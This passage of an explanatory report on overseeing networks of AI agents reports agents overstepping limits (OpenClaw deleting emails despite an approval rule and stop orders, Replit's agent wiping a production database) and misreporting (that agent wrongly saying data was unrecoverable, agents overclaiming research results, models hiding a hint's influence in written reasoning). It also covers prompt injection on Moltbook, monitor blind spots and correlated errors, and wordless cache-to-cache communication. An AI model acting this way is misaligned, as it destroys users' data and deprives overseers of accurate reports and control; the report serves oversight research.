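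Staff could have disconnected the system themselves, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do it. They had some reason to hesitate because the system normally handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. Searching for the cause first is sensible when a fault costs little per minute, but this one eventually cost about $10 million per minute.

Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied Rule 15c3-5. They mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order system failed. An inspector enforcing the AI Act could make the same mistake by checking only for a trained employee and a stop button.

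### A record of every order

In 2010 the E-mini already had detailed trading records. For each trade, CME gave the CFTC the buyer's and seller's account identifiers, the price, the quantity, the time and a sequence number. Share trades were harder to follow because they took place on many exchanges with separate records. In 2012 the SEC therefore adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

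The CAT links the stages of an order. If a broker splits an order between two exchanges and cancels part of it, an investigator can follow all the pieces. Firms must keep their clocks synchronised, since otherwise a cancellation might appear to precede the order. They normally have until the next morning to report, so the CAT could not have stopped Knight. The body that runs it calls it a historical audit trail rather than a real-time system, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

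The Consolidated Audit Trail takes in hundreds of billions of events on an ordinary trading day, far more than the 1.44 billion messages of the hypothetical agent network. Its original budget for 2025 was about $250 million, or roughly $1 million per trading day. That is less than a cent per thousand events, so a large industry can afford to keep linked records at this volume. People search the records by account, share or minute instead of reading them in order.

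The industry has nevertheless fought over who should pay for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the costs, because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers. SIFMA, a trade association that represents brokers, complains of insular decisions and large cost overruns in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The other main objection was privacy. The SEC has since ended the reporting of personal information, as its chairman told the operating committee (Atkins 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Investigators who want a customer's name now have to ask the broker.

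Cutting costs can also leave investigators with less data. The law firm Katten describes proposals to save $55 million to $73 million a year, partly by allowing the deletion of data more than three years old. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, so deleting data after three years could prevent some investigations.

In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it should "eliminate the CAT in favor of developing a different audit trail". According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the SEC proposed in November to take over the system from 29 exchanges and associations. Under the proposal, Congress would fund the system, and firms would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC. Newsroom America reports that the plan would also rescind Rule 613. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the existing system continues until the SEC adopts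 a final rule.

The CAT covers shares and listed options but still not futures, so on its own it would not contain the E-mini orders that the regulators' account of the flash crash begins with.

### Two agents that deleted data

Much less is known about failures of AI agents, and the best accounts often come from the people affected. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described one on X. She used OpenClaw, open-source software that runs a language model as an agent on the user's computer. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

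The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue saw this on her phone as it happened and typed several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there. She had noticed and understood the problem in time to save part of her inbox, but the control within reach did not work. A typed message only gives the model more text to process, while ending the program on the computer stops the agent however the model responds to that text.

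Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction when its software shortened the conversation. Such software replaces older text with a summary once the text becomes too long for the model. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. Her diagnosis is plausible, though only her account and the software's logs could support it. If she is right, her approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation and was lost when the larger inbox made the conversation too long.

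In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its users. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin found out afterwards, so he had no chance to stop it. The agent's account of the damage was also partly wrong. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Had he believed the agent, he might have lost the data. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Many news reports repeated this, but an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused its actions.

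Like Yue's approval rule, the freeze was an instruction that no software enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production databases. An agent working on the development copy can then make the same mistake without touching customers' data.

These two accounts can't show how often agents delete things. Both authors had large audiences, and both stories were striking enough to spread. If a million people let agents tidy their inboxes and ten disasters made the news, the total could be ten or ten thousand, with most of them suffered by people with few followers. The accounts also leave out the times when a user typed "stop" and the agent stopped.

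The market cases have a similar bias. Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about 6 May 2010, but hardly anyone studies the days when a broker's limit blocks a faulty order. A collection of disasters therefore makes automatic limits look rarer, and perhaps less effective, than they are. One case is still enough to refute a claim that something always happens, such as that an agent will always obey an order to stop.

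### What agent networks may lack

| Case | What people could see, and when | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Falling prices as they happened, but not the cause | Probably the automatic five-second pause |
| Knight Capital | Emails 90 minutes before trading, then growing holdings | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| OpenClaw | Deletions as they happened | Typed orders failed, but stopping it on the computer worked |
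| Replit | The loss, after it had happened | Nothing; a restore recovered the data |

In three of the four cases, people noticed the problem while it was happening. More information would have helped the Knight engineers, who made matters worse because they misjudged the cause, but it would hardly have helped Yue. An earlier automatic limit would have helped in all four cases, without requiring anyone to understand the fault.

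Such limits are easier to set in markets, where prices and holdings are measured in agreed units and a 7 per cent fall means the same to everyone. Deleting 500 emails, by contrast, may be a disaster or exactly what the owner wanted. A cap on deletions per minute would at least have given Yue time to reach her computer, but it would also slow every legitimate clean-up.

Reconstructing events depends even more on the standards and rules that markets share. An investigator can follow an order because firms use common identifiers and message formats, and because a regulator can compel them to report. The five firms in the credit card example have no common case number. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. Yue's and Lemkin's agents were close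 to the first and simplest of these. Replit could separate the databases by itself, without waiting for a standard or a law.

In an open network, no single company can pause every agent. If a false figure spread between agents with thousands of different owners, it might reach a million agents in about 20 seconds, and a provider that paused its own would leave the others running. The stock market had this problem in 2010, when shares kept collapsing after the futures had recovered. Regulators with authority over every exchange had to impose common halts, and they took about three years to introduce the present ones.

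## Measurements of AI agents communicating with one another

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and let outsiders watch a very large number of agents with different owners exchange messages. It works like the discussion forum Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, the software that deleted Summer Yue's emails. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) records that Meta bought the site on 10 March.

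*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent takes part in Moltbook. Its owner installs a file of instructions from the site. The agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes (every few hours before 5 February) and works through it. It looks at the newest posts, may comment on one, and may write one itself.

### How many agents, and how many messages

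Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook had over 1.6 million registered agents by 5 February, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported over 2.6 million a week later. A homepage screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows 2.8 million. These numbers mean little, because early on anyone could register thousands of agents with a simple script.

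In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) instead counted agents that had posted or commented at least once between 27 January and 6 October. They found 184,909, less than 7 per cent of 2.8 million. Most of these agents did not stay, and the number active in a given week fell more than tenfold from a peak near 124,000 during the launch.

Estimates of the number of messages differ mainly because researchers stopped collecting data on different dates. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers only the first nine days, while *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) covers data through the end of July.

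| Collection | End date (2026) | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1.31 million | 6.7 million |
| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | 2.62 million | 1.21 million |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | 31 July | 3.25 million | 17.7 million |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4.19 million | 19.6 million |

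The archive by Gautam and colleagues has twice as many posts as the collection above it but far fewer comments. Moltbook limits how much a program may download, and the archive missed most comments. The site reported 14.3 million comments by 29 March, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), so the archive holds less than a tenth of them. The missing replies make exchanges look one-sided to anyone using the archive to study conversations.

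Even the largest collection overstates how much the agents discussed. De Marzo and colleagues found that about half of their stored comments were on 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded, and these posts made up less than 1 per cent of the total.

By October the agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day. About forty people could read that many if each read 1,200 messages a day. On the busiest day in early February, the agents wrote 2.2 million comments, which would have taken about 1,800 people to read at that rate.

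### Quick replies and short conversations

Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median of 55 seconds between a post and its first comment, among the 40.4 per cent of posts that received any comment. Zhang and colleagues found a median of 16 seconds in the first nine days.

Comments can arrive this quickly even if no agent watches the site continuously. If 15,000 agents each visit every 30 minutes, at scattered times, about eight arrive every second, so one of them can comment within a minute although each is away nearly all the time. The effect on an overseer is the same either way. A moderator could read a particular post in 55 seconds, since half of all posts are under about 130 characters, but she would have to know which post to look at.

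In 85.6 per cent of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13 per cent of discussions were completely flat, but they looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments, whereas the typical thread in the other study had two commenters and little chance to branch. Even the long discussions were usually only three levels deep.

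Agents also seldom responded to those that responded to them. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1.15 million cases in which one agent had responded to another, and the other agent had also responded to the first in 3.3 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues found 4.1 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 to 60 per cent as normal for human communities and 22 per cent for Twitter, though the Twitter figure measures who follows whom and is not really comparable. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* compares Moltbook directly with Reddit and also finds much less back-and-forth on Moltbook.

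Zerhoudi and colleagues blame the checklist, which for the first month did not include a step for checking replies to an agent's own posts. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence so far is against it. The site made replying the top priority around 1 March, and the share of threads in which authors took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent over the next four days, though that may be too short a period to show an effect.

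Short, one-sided exchanges are easy to oversee because a reviewer who picks a single message usually has all the context. They are a poor guide to overseeing agents that work together. Nothing on Moltbook depended on whether an agent answered, but in the credit card example, each firm's agent has to use what the previous one sent, and a reviewer can find the misread salary only by reading the messages together.

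Using Moltbook to predict how errors spread raises a similar problem. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless warn that misinformation could reach the whole population through its best-connected members, partly because agents have followed majorities in experiments. Both could be right, because an agent may keep its usual topics and style and still accept a false figure, or run a command, that it reads in someone else's post.

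### What anyone could read

The messages were mostly in plain language. Li, Ma and colleagues classified 88.8 per cent of 122,438 early posts as English and found them generally easy to read. Researchers could therefore search the messages for problems, and they found several kinds.

Some posts contained what looked like credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use someone's account. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings that matched the patterns of such keys. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched a much longer period with different patterns and found only a few dozen. None of those they could test worked, but some were several days old by then, so their owners may have cancelled them. Others gave no clue to what they opened. The public posts therefore show that agents publish strings resembling keys, but not that any were live when posted.

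Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35 per cent, as prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. They used a list of 11 text patterns and did not check how often the matches were wrong. Some of the patterns would also match an ordinary programming example.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) reported a much higher figure, finding "action-inducing language" in 18.4 per cent of 39,026 posts. A post counted if it contained at least one word from a list that included "use" and "should", so "We should all be kinder" would qualify. Such posts drew more warnings from other agents than the rest did.

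Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9 per cent of the responses to hostile posts as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive, but these figures don't show whether any agent obeyed, because an agent can agree in a comment without acting, or act without commenting. One post contained a hidden, harmless instruction to reply with a particular word, so any agent that followed it could be identified from its reply. Planting harmless instructions that produce a visible response would be a sound way to measure obedience, much as planted errors are used to measure the attention of human reviewers.

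Researchers could also read the instructions that Moltbook gave to every agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files with the agents' behaviour before and after each change. When the site limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. The instructions had long encouraged agents to upvote good contributions, but agents rarely did. After voting became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

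They conclude that hard limits work and soft guidance doesn't. The claim about hard limits is convincing for the limit on new agents. But they also count the rewritten checklist of 1 March as a hard limit, though its rule against posting "just because it's been a while" was only a written instruction. Daily posts fell by 48 per cent after the rewrite, so for these agents, where an instruction was placed may have mattered as much as whether software enforced it. The comparisons also lack a control group, and other things changed at the same time. After the site banned cryptocurrency promotion from its main community, such posts there fell by 83 per cent, but their share fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, because the agents were posting less of everything.

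### What the public record left out

The clearest leak was outside the public posts. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on 31 January. The database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained plain-text keys that looked usable for other companies' services, including OpenAI's. Moltbook secured the database within hours. Researchers who collect only public posts would have missed these exchanges, and agents or their owners had apparently chosen the private channel for sharing secrets.

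The same security flaw let anyone post as any agent or rewrite existing posts. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told Fortune that nobody could verify whether a given post came from an agent or a person.

The number of people who own the agents is uncertain. Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 owners, nearly all with one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. However, they counted more than a month later and included only agents whose profiles linked to an account on X. Someone running hundreds of agents from a script had little reason to link them all. Zhang and colleagues found one identical message 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which is unlikely if those agents had 136 independent owners.

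Researchers could see the checklist from Moltbook, but the file in which each owner describes the agent's personality and aims was also private. If an agent praised a cryptocurrency, researchers could not tell from the public record whether its owner had told it to or it had picked up the idea on the site.

For safety, the largest gap in the Moltbook data is probably what the agents did elsewhere. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, many also worked as personal assistants or coding tools. If an agent read a post telling it to send a file to a stranger, and did so from its owner's computer, Moltbook would keep the post and the computer might keep a log of the transfer, but only someone with both records could connect them.

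Moltbook's public data revealed patterns, such as floods of identical posts, but could not be used to reconstruct most incidents. Access also depended on the site's permission, and Moltbook could close its public interface at any time. Companies' internal agents have never had a public interface.

### Separating people from agents by their timing

Several Moltbook posts became world news in the first week. In them, agents seemed to be discovering consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion and planning against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated whether people were behind these posts. The study relied mainly on when accounts posted, but it also examined wording, reply chains and coordination between accounts.

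Li assumed that an agent left alone posts on its schedule, whereas a person prompts it to post at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2, while one with three posts in quick succession and then a gap of 15 hours scores well over 1. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

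Li classified 15.3 per cent of 9,838 accounts as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. These figures exclude the 82 per cent of all authors who had posted too rarely to classify. Li also traced six famous themes to the first account that raised each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Li concluded that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

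The timing evidence can't establish this, though it may well be true. If an agent visits on a perfect schedule but posts at random on a share p of its visits, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though no human is involved. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits. If its owner also switches the computer off at night, the score rises further.

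Irregular timing is also common among accounts that are obviously automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 busiest accounts that were still active. One of these accounts had acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a person typing.

Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown after the security breach, when every owner had to log their agent in again. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7 per cent of authors in the first six hours. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. These statements contradict each other, and the check depends on which is correct.

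The finding about the six themes is also weaker than it sounds, because timing data were available for the first author of only four of them. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, there is about an even chance that four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones. Posts against humanity became seven times rarer after the shutdown, which is better evidence, since one would expect this if a few people had been pushing them and lost interest. However, a change in the mix of accounts could have had the same effect.

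Li's evidence for coordination is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the collected comments, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. This is hard to explain without a common operator or script, whether a person or a model wrote the comments.

Zhang and colleagues also inferred human involvement from timing, because activity in the first nine days peaked during American and European working hours. Gautam and colleagues found that posts over 78 days were spread almost evenly around the clock. Owners may have been more involved at the start. "Human or agent" is a crude division for this site, since every agent had an owner who set it up and could redirect it at any time.

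### Passing numbers instead of words

Moltbook's agents wrote in English because the site accepts text and people wrote most of what language models learn from. Li's figures only count posts that mention a secret language, so they don't confirm the excited talk of agents inventing one. A more practical reason to expect messages that people can't read is that text is a slow way for two models to exchange information.

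A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers that passes through many layers of calculation. At every layer, the model stores two more lists for each token, called a key and a value. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information passed on to them. These lists form the model's cache, which saves it from reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

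When one model writes to another, it has to reduce its internal state to one token at a time. The second model reads those tokens and builds its own cache from scratch. The first model may have represented several possible meanings of a phrase, but the second receives only the words.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for one model to pass information to another without writing text. Both models read the question. A small additional network, trained for that pair of models, converts the first model's cache into the second model's format and merges the two caches layer by layer. The network also learns which layers benefit from merging. The second model then answers in ordinary text. Accuracy was roughly 3 to 5 per cent higher than when the models exchanged text, and answers came about twice as fast.

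*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), by Zou, Yang and colleagues, describes agents that neither reason nor communicate in words. A model normally picks a token and takes it as its next input. In this system, each agent instead feeds its last internal state back in, repeats this for a number of steps, and passes its cache to the next agent. Only the last agent produces text. The method needs no extra training. On nine sets of test questions, it was up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, ran about four times as fast as agents exchanging text, and used 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens.

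Those are large savings for a company that runs many agents, although both papers tested fairly small models on questions with known answers. The method also requires access to each model's internals, which a firm can arrange much more easily among its own agents than with a competitor's. Agents will therefore probably continue to communicate in text longest when they belong to different organisations.

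Storing the caches would also be a burden. If a model keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token and has 36 layers, its cache for a 100-word message is about 19 megabytes, compared with well under a kilobyte for the words. A day's traffic in the hypothetical million-agent network would take up about 27,000 terabytes as caches, but fits on one hard drive as text. An investigator could avoid storing the caches by keeping the original inputs and the exact models and running them again, but she still couldn't read the result.

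If the bank's agents worked like this, the engineer could no longer read a handoff and notice that "income: 3,400" might mean a month or a year. She could still change the applicant's income, rerun the case and compare the outcomes, so she could still explain a decision and estimate an error rate. But it would be much harder to find the step where a case went wrong, or to stop a bad handoff before the next agent used it.

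### Does written reasoning reflect what a model does?

Readable text is useful only if it relates to the model's behaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that the reasoning that models write before they answer is a valuable but fragile source of information. On a hard problem, a model needs the text as working memory because it can do only limited calculation between tokens, so what it writes is part of how it reaches the answer. On easier problems it doesn't need the text, which is then informative only to the extent that the model happens to write down what matters.

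Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

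Later evidence from OpenAI was more encouraging. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning revealed more misbehaviour than examining only its actions and answers, and that longer reasoning generally revealed more. This kind of monitoring worked fairly well, though not perfectly, for most of the leading models they tested.

These results are reasonably consistent. A model can use a hint without writing anything down because no working out is needed, but a long task with many steps is harder to complete that way. An overseer can therefore rely more on the trace of a difficult calculation than on a stated motive for a simple choice. A refused applicant is in a worse position, because someone who asks "why me?" often wants to know about a single influence on the decision. The models in these studies are all old by now, so a company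 would have to repeat the tests on the ones it uses.

Korbak and colleagues worry that the text could become less informative without anyone intending it. Developers train models to get the final answer right, and often to use fewer tokens. Neither goal rewards a sentence that only a human reader needs. Models may then drop steps, adopt odd abbreviations or, with designs like those of Zou and colleagues, do most of their work without words. A separate danger is that a model deliberately writes reasoning to mislead its overseers, and fluent text is not evidence against this.

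Developers can measure drift towards efficiency. They could show people the first half of a trace, ask them what the model will do next, and compare their scores across model versions. If readers did steadily worse on equally hard tasks, the developer would know before release that the traces were becoming less useful. Readable handoff formats would not prevent this, because an agent can fill in a clear form after reasoning that nobody can follow.

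## Tests of AI systems that review on people's behalf

An AI model can read a log in seconds and doesn't get tired, so companies often use one model to check the work of others. The reviewing model usually does one of three tasks. It may decide whether an agent can take a single action, such as deleting a folder. It may score finished cases so that people can read the most suspicious first. Or it may search or summarise a large collection of traces to answer a question.

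Mistakes have different consequences in each task. A reviewer that decides whether to allow deletions can let a harmful one through or delay useful work by blocking a harmless one. If a reviewer ranks a bad case near the bottom, probably nobody will read it. A bad summary can mislead people about thousands of cases at once.

### Blocking actions and ranking cases

In the clearest result on blocking, Anthropic's auto mode stopped 89 per cent of planted dangerous commands. OpenAI has a similar check, called auto-review, in its Codex and ChatGPT Work products. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra describes a test on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, in which the model did better with OpenAI's default safeguards on. Those safeguards include a confirmation policy as well as auto-review, so the test doesn't show how much auto-review contributed.

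A high block rate means little without the rate of false alarms, since a reviewer that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. If an agent takes 200 actions in a session and the reviewer wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, it interrupts the work twice, and users who find the interruptions annoying may switch the reviewer off.

Cost is less of an obstacle. If a model can check a 100-word message for a hundredth of a cent, checking all the traffic in the hypothetical million-agent network would cost $144,000 a day. The 1.2 million people needed to read it would cost $120 million a day, even at $100 each.

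Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested ranking in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using short factual claims, which are much simpler than logs. They took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector to score how likely each was to be false. On the kinds of data it had trained on, the detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On new datasets, this fell to between 64 and 66 per cent.

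That drop greatly reduces the number of faults reviewers would find. If faults are rare and the scores for faulty and sound cases follow two bell curves of equal width, people who read the highest-ranked tenth of cases would find about half the faults at 82 per cent, but less than a quarter at 65. A company that tested its ranking on last year's cases could therefore find far fewer faults than it expected when it starts monitoring a new agent.

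### Putting questions to thousands of logs

A single agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, an AI research organisation. At 300,000 tokens, or roughly 225,000 words, it would take a person 15 hours to read. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Docent*, presented Transluce's tool for analysing many such transcripts in minutes. As its documentation describes, an investigation can go like this:

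1. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as why an agent keeps failing a set of tests. It helps to define what counts as a failure.
2. Docent's own agent drafts a plan. Some steps are database queries that pick out particular runs, for example all the failed ones.
3. A model reads each selected transcript separately and answers a fixed question about it. One of Transluce's examples is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, why.
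4. A further step groups the answers, perhaps by cause.
5. The user receives a report, and can open the plan to trace a claim back to the runs behind it.

If the user finds a behaviour worth counting, Docent can help turn a vague term like "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model applies to every run. Transluce also lets people record their own judgements on individual runs, which they need to know how often the model is wrong.

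In the credit card example, an auditor could ask for every case in which one agent passed on an income without labeling it monthly or yearly, and the next agent assumed one or the other. A keyword search would find few of these cases. She would still need the joined logs, because no tool can read records that another firm hasn't shared.

Tracing a claim back also has limits. Transluce warns that each step can cite only what the user or the plan passed directly into it. The grouping step may therefore cite the earlier answers and not the transcripts, so a reader who wants to check the transcripts has to go back one more step. Nothing in the report points the user to runs that the model wrongly passed over.

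Counts made by a reviewing model need particular care. Suppose 100 runs out of 10,000 involve cheating, and the model recognises 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest runs. It will flag 278 runs. People who know both error rates can correct the count by calculating (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), which gives the true rate of 1 per cent, or 100 cases. But if they had measured the false alarm rate as 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the same calculation would give 36 cases. Having people check the 278 flagged runs is safer, though they would find only the 80 real cases among them and not the 20 that the model missed.

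### What a summary can get wrong

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried giving its own routine work to leading models and graded the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

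The 22 per cent figure was correct, but the explanation for it was wrong. Someone who read only the summary would have concluded that the tested models were weak. Checking the settings could have revealed the real cause. In an incident investigation, the same kind of mistake could lead a company to replace a component that worked.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the employee standard on any task. In research work, the models struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. A summary of 10,000 logs has to leave out nearly everything, so poor judgement about what matters is a serious weakness for this job.

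This evidence is indirect because Epoch's tasks weren't log reviews. But Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. By the same logic, a model should be more reliable at finding every run with a missing file than at deciding what is important in the collection. The models are also improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

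Letting an agent summarise its own work is riskier still. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability did not reduce the models' bias towards their own work and could make it worse.

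AI reviewers can't detect some errors because they can't do the necessary checks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the example of a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5. To detect it, a judge has to open the project file and inspect the geometry, which a model won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. However, the gap between automated and human judges is sometimes small. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, the automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

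### Why a second reviewer may add little

An obvious response is to add another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If the first misses a share p₁ of bad actions and the second a share p₂, the share that both miss is:

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the reviewers err independently, and it rises as their mistakes overlap. Suppose agents attempt 10,000 bad actions, one reviewer misses 10 per cent and the other misses 5 per cent. The better reviewer alone would let 500 through. An action now gets through only if both miss it:

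| Correlation between errors | Bad actions that both miss | Further actions stopped by adding the weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50 | 450 |
| 0.25 | 213 | 287 |
| 0.39 | 305 | 195 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 500 | 0 |

Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent would make the system ten times safer than the better reviewer alone. If their mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the second reviewer would add cost without stopping anything more. The figures between these extremes are realistic, at least for the kinds of questions researchers have tested. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between models' answers on factual claims, and a study of AI judges found 0.39.

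*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote matched the majority answer of 100 people 72 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent, so adding the other eight barely improved the result.

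Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Nine judges with a correlation, ρ, of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges would never raise that above 2.6. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. Human annotators of the same sentences were worth 5.8 independent votes, so their mistakes overlapped much less.

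Disagreement between the judges was not very useful for deciding which items a person should check. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. A company that sent every disagreement to a person would have had 681 items reviewed and still missed about 29 errors. The sentences were deliberately varied in difficulty, and people disagreed about many of them too, so a panel would probably do better on clearly dangerous commands. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

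Newer models may not make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. That baseline is a little low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and students would also choose the same ones more than a third of the time. But whatever the cause, a reviewer that makes the same error as the agent will not catch it.

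The pattern can be stronger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which model that was.

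Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the first model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. Hiding which model wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it would not prevent these errors.

Companies often try to solve the problem by choosing a reviewer from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose slightly. The accuracy of each model mattered more, so a company choosing a second reviewer should consider its error rate before its developer.

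### When the agents can see the monitoring

Automated reviewers may also punish an agent for what they find, for instance by cutting its budget. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, simulated this in 4,320 games with AI agents. Each game had 15 rounds and five players, and all five players ran on the same model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every player received 10 points a round and could keep them or put them into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and divided it equally among the players. The group earned most if everyone contributed, but each player earned more by keeping its points while the others contributed.

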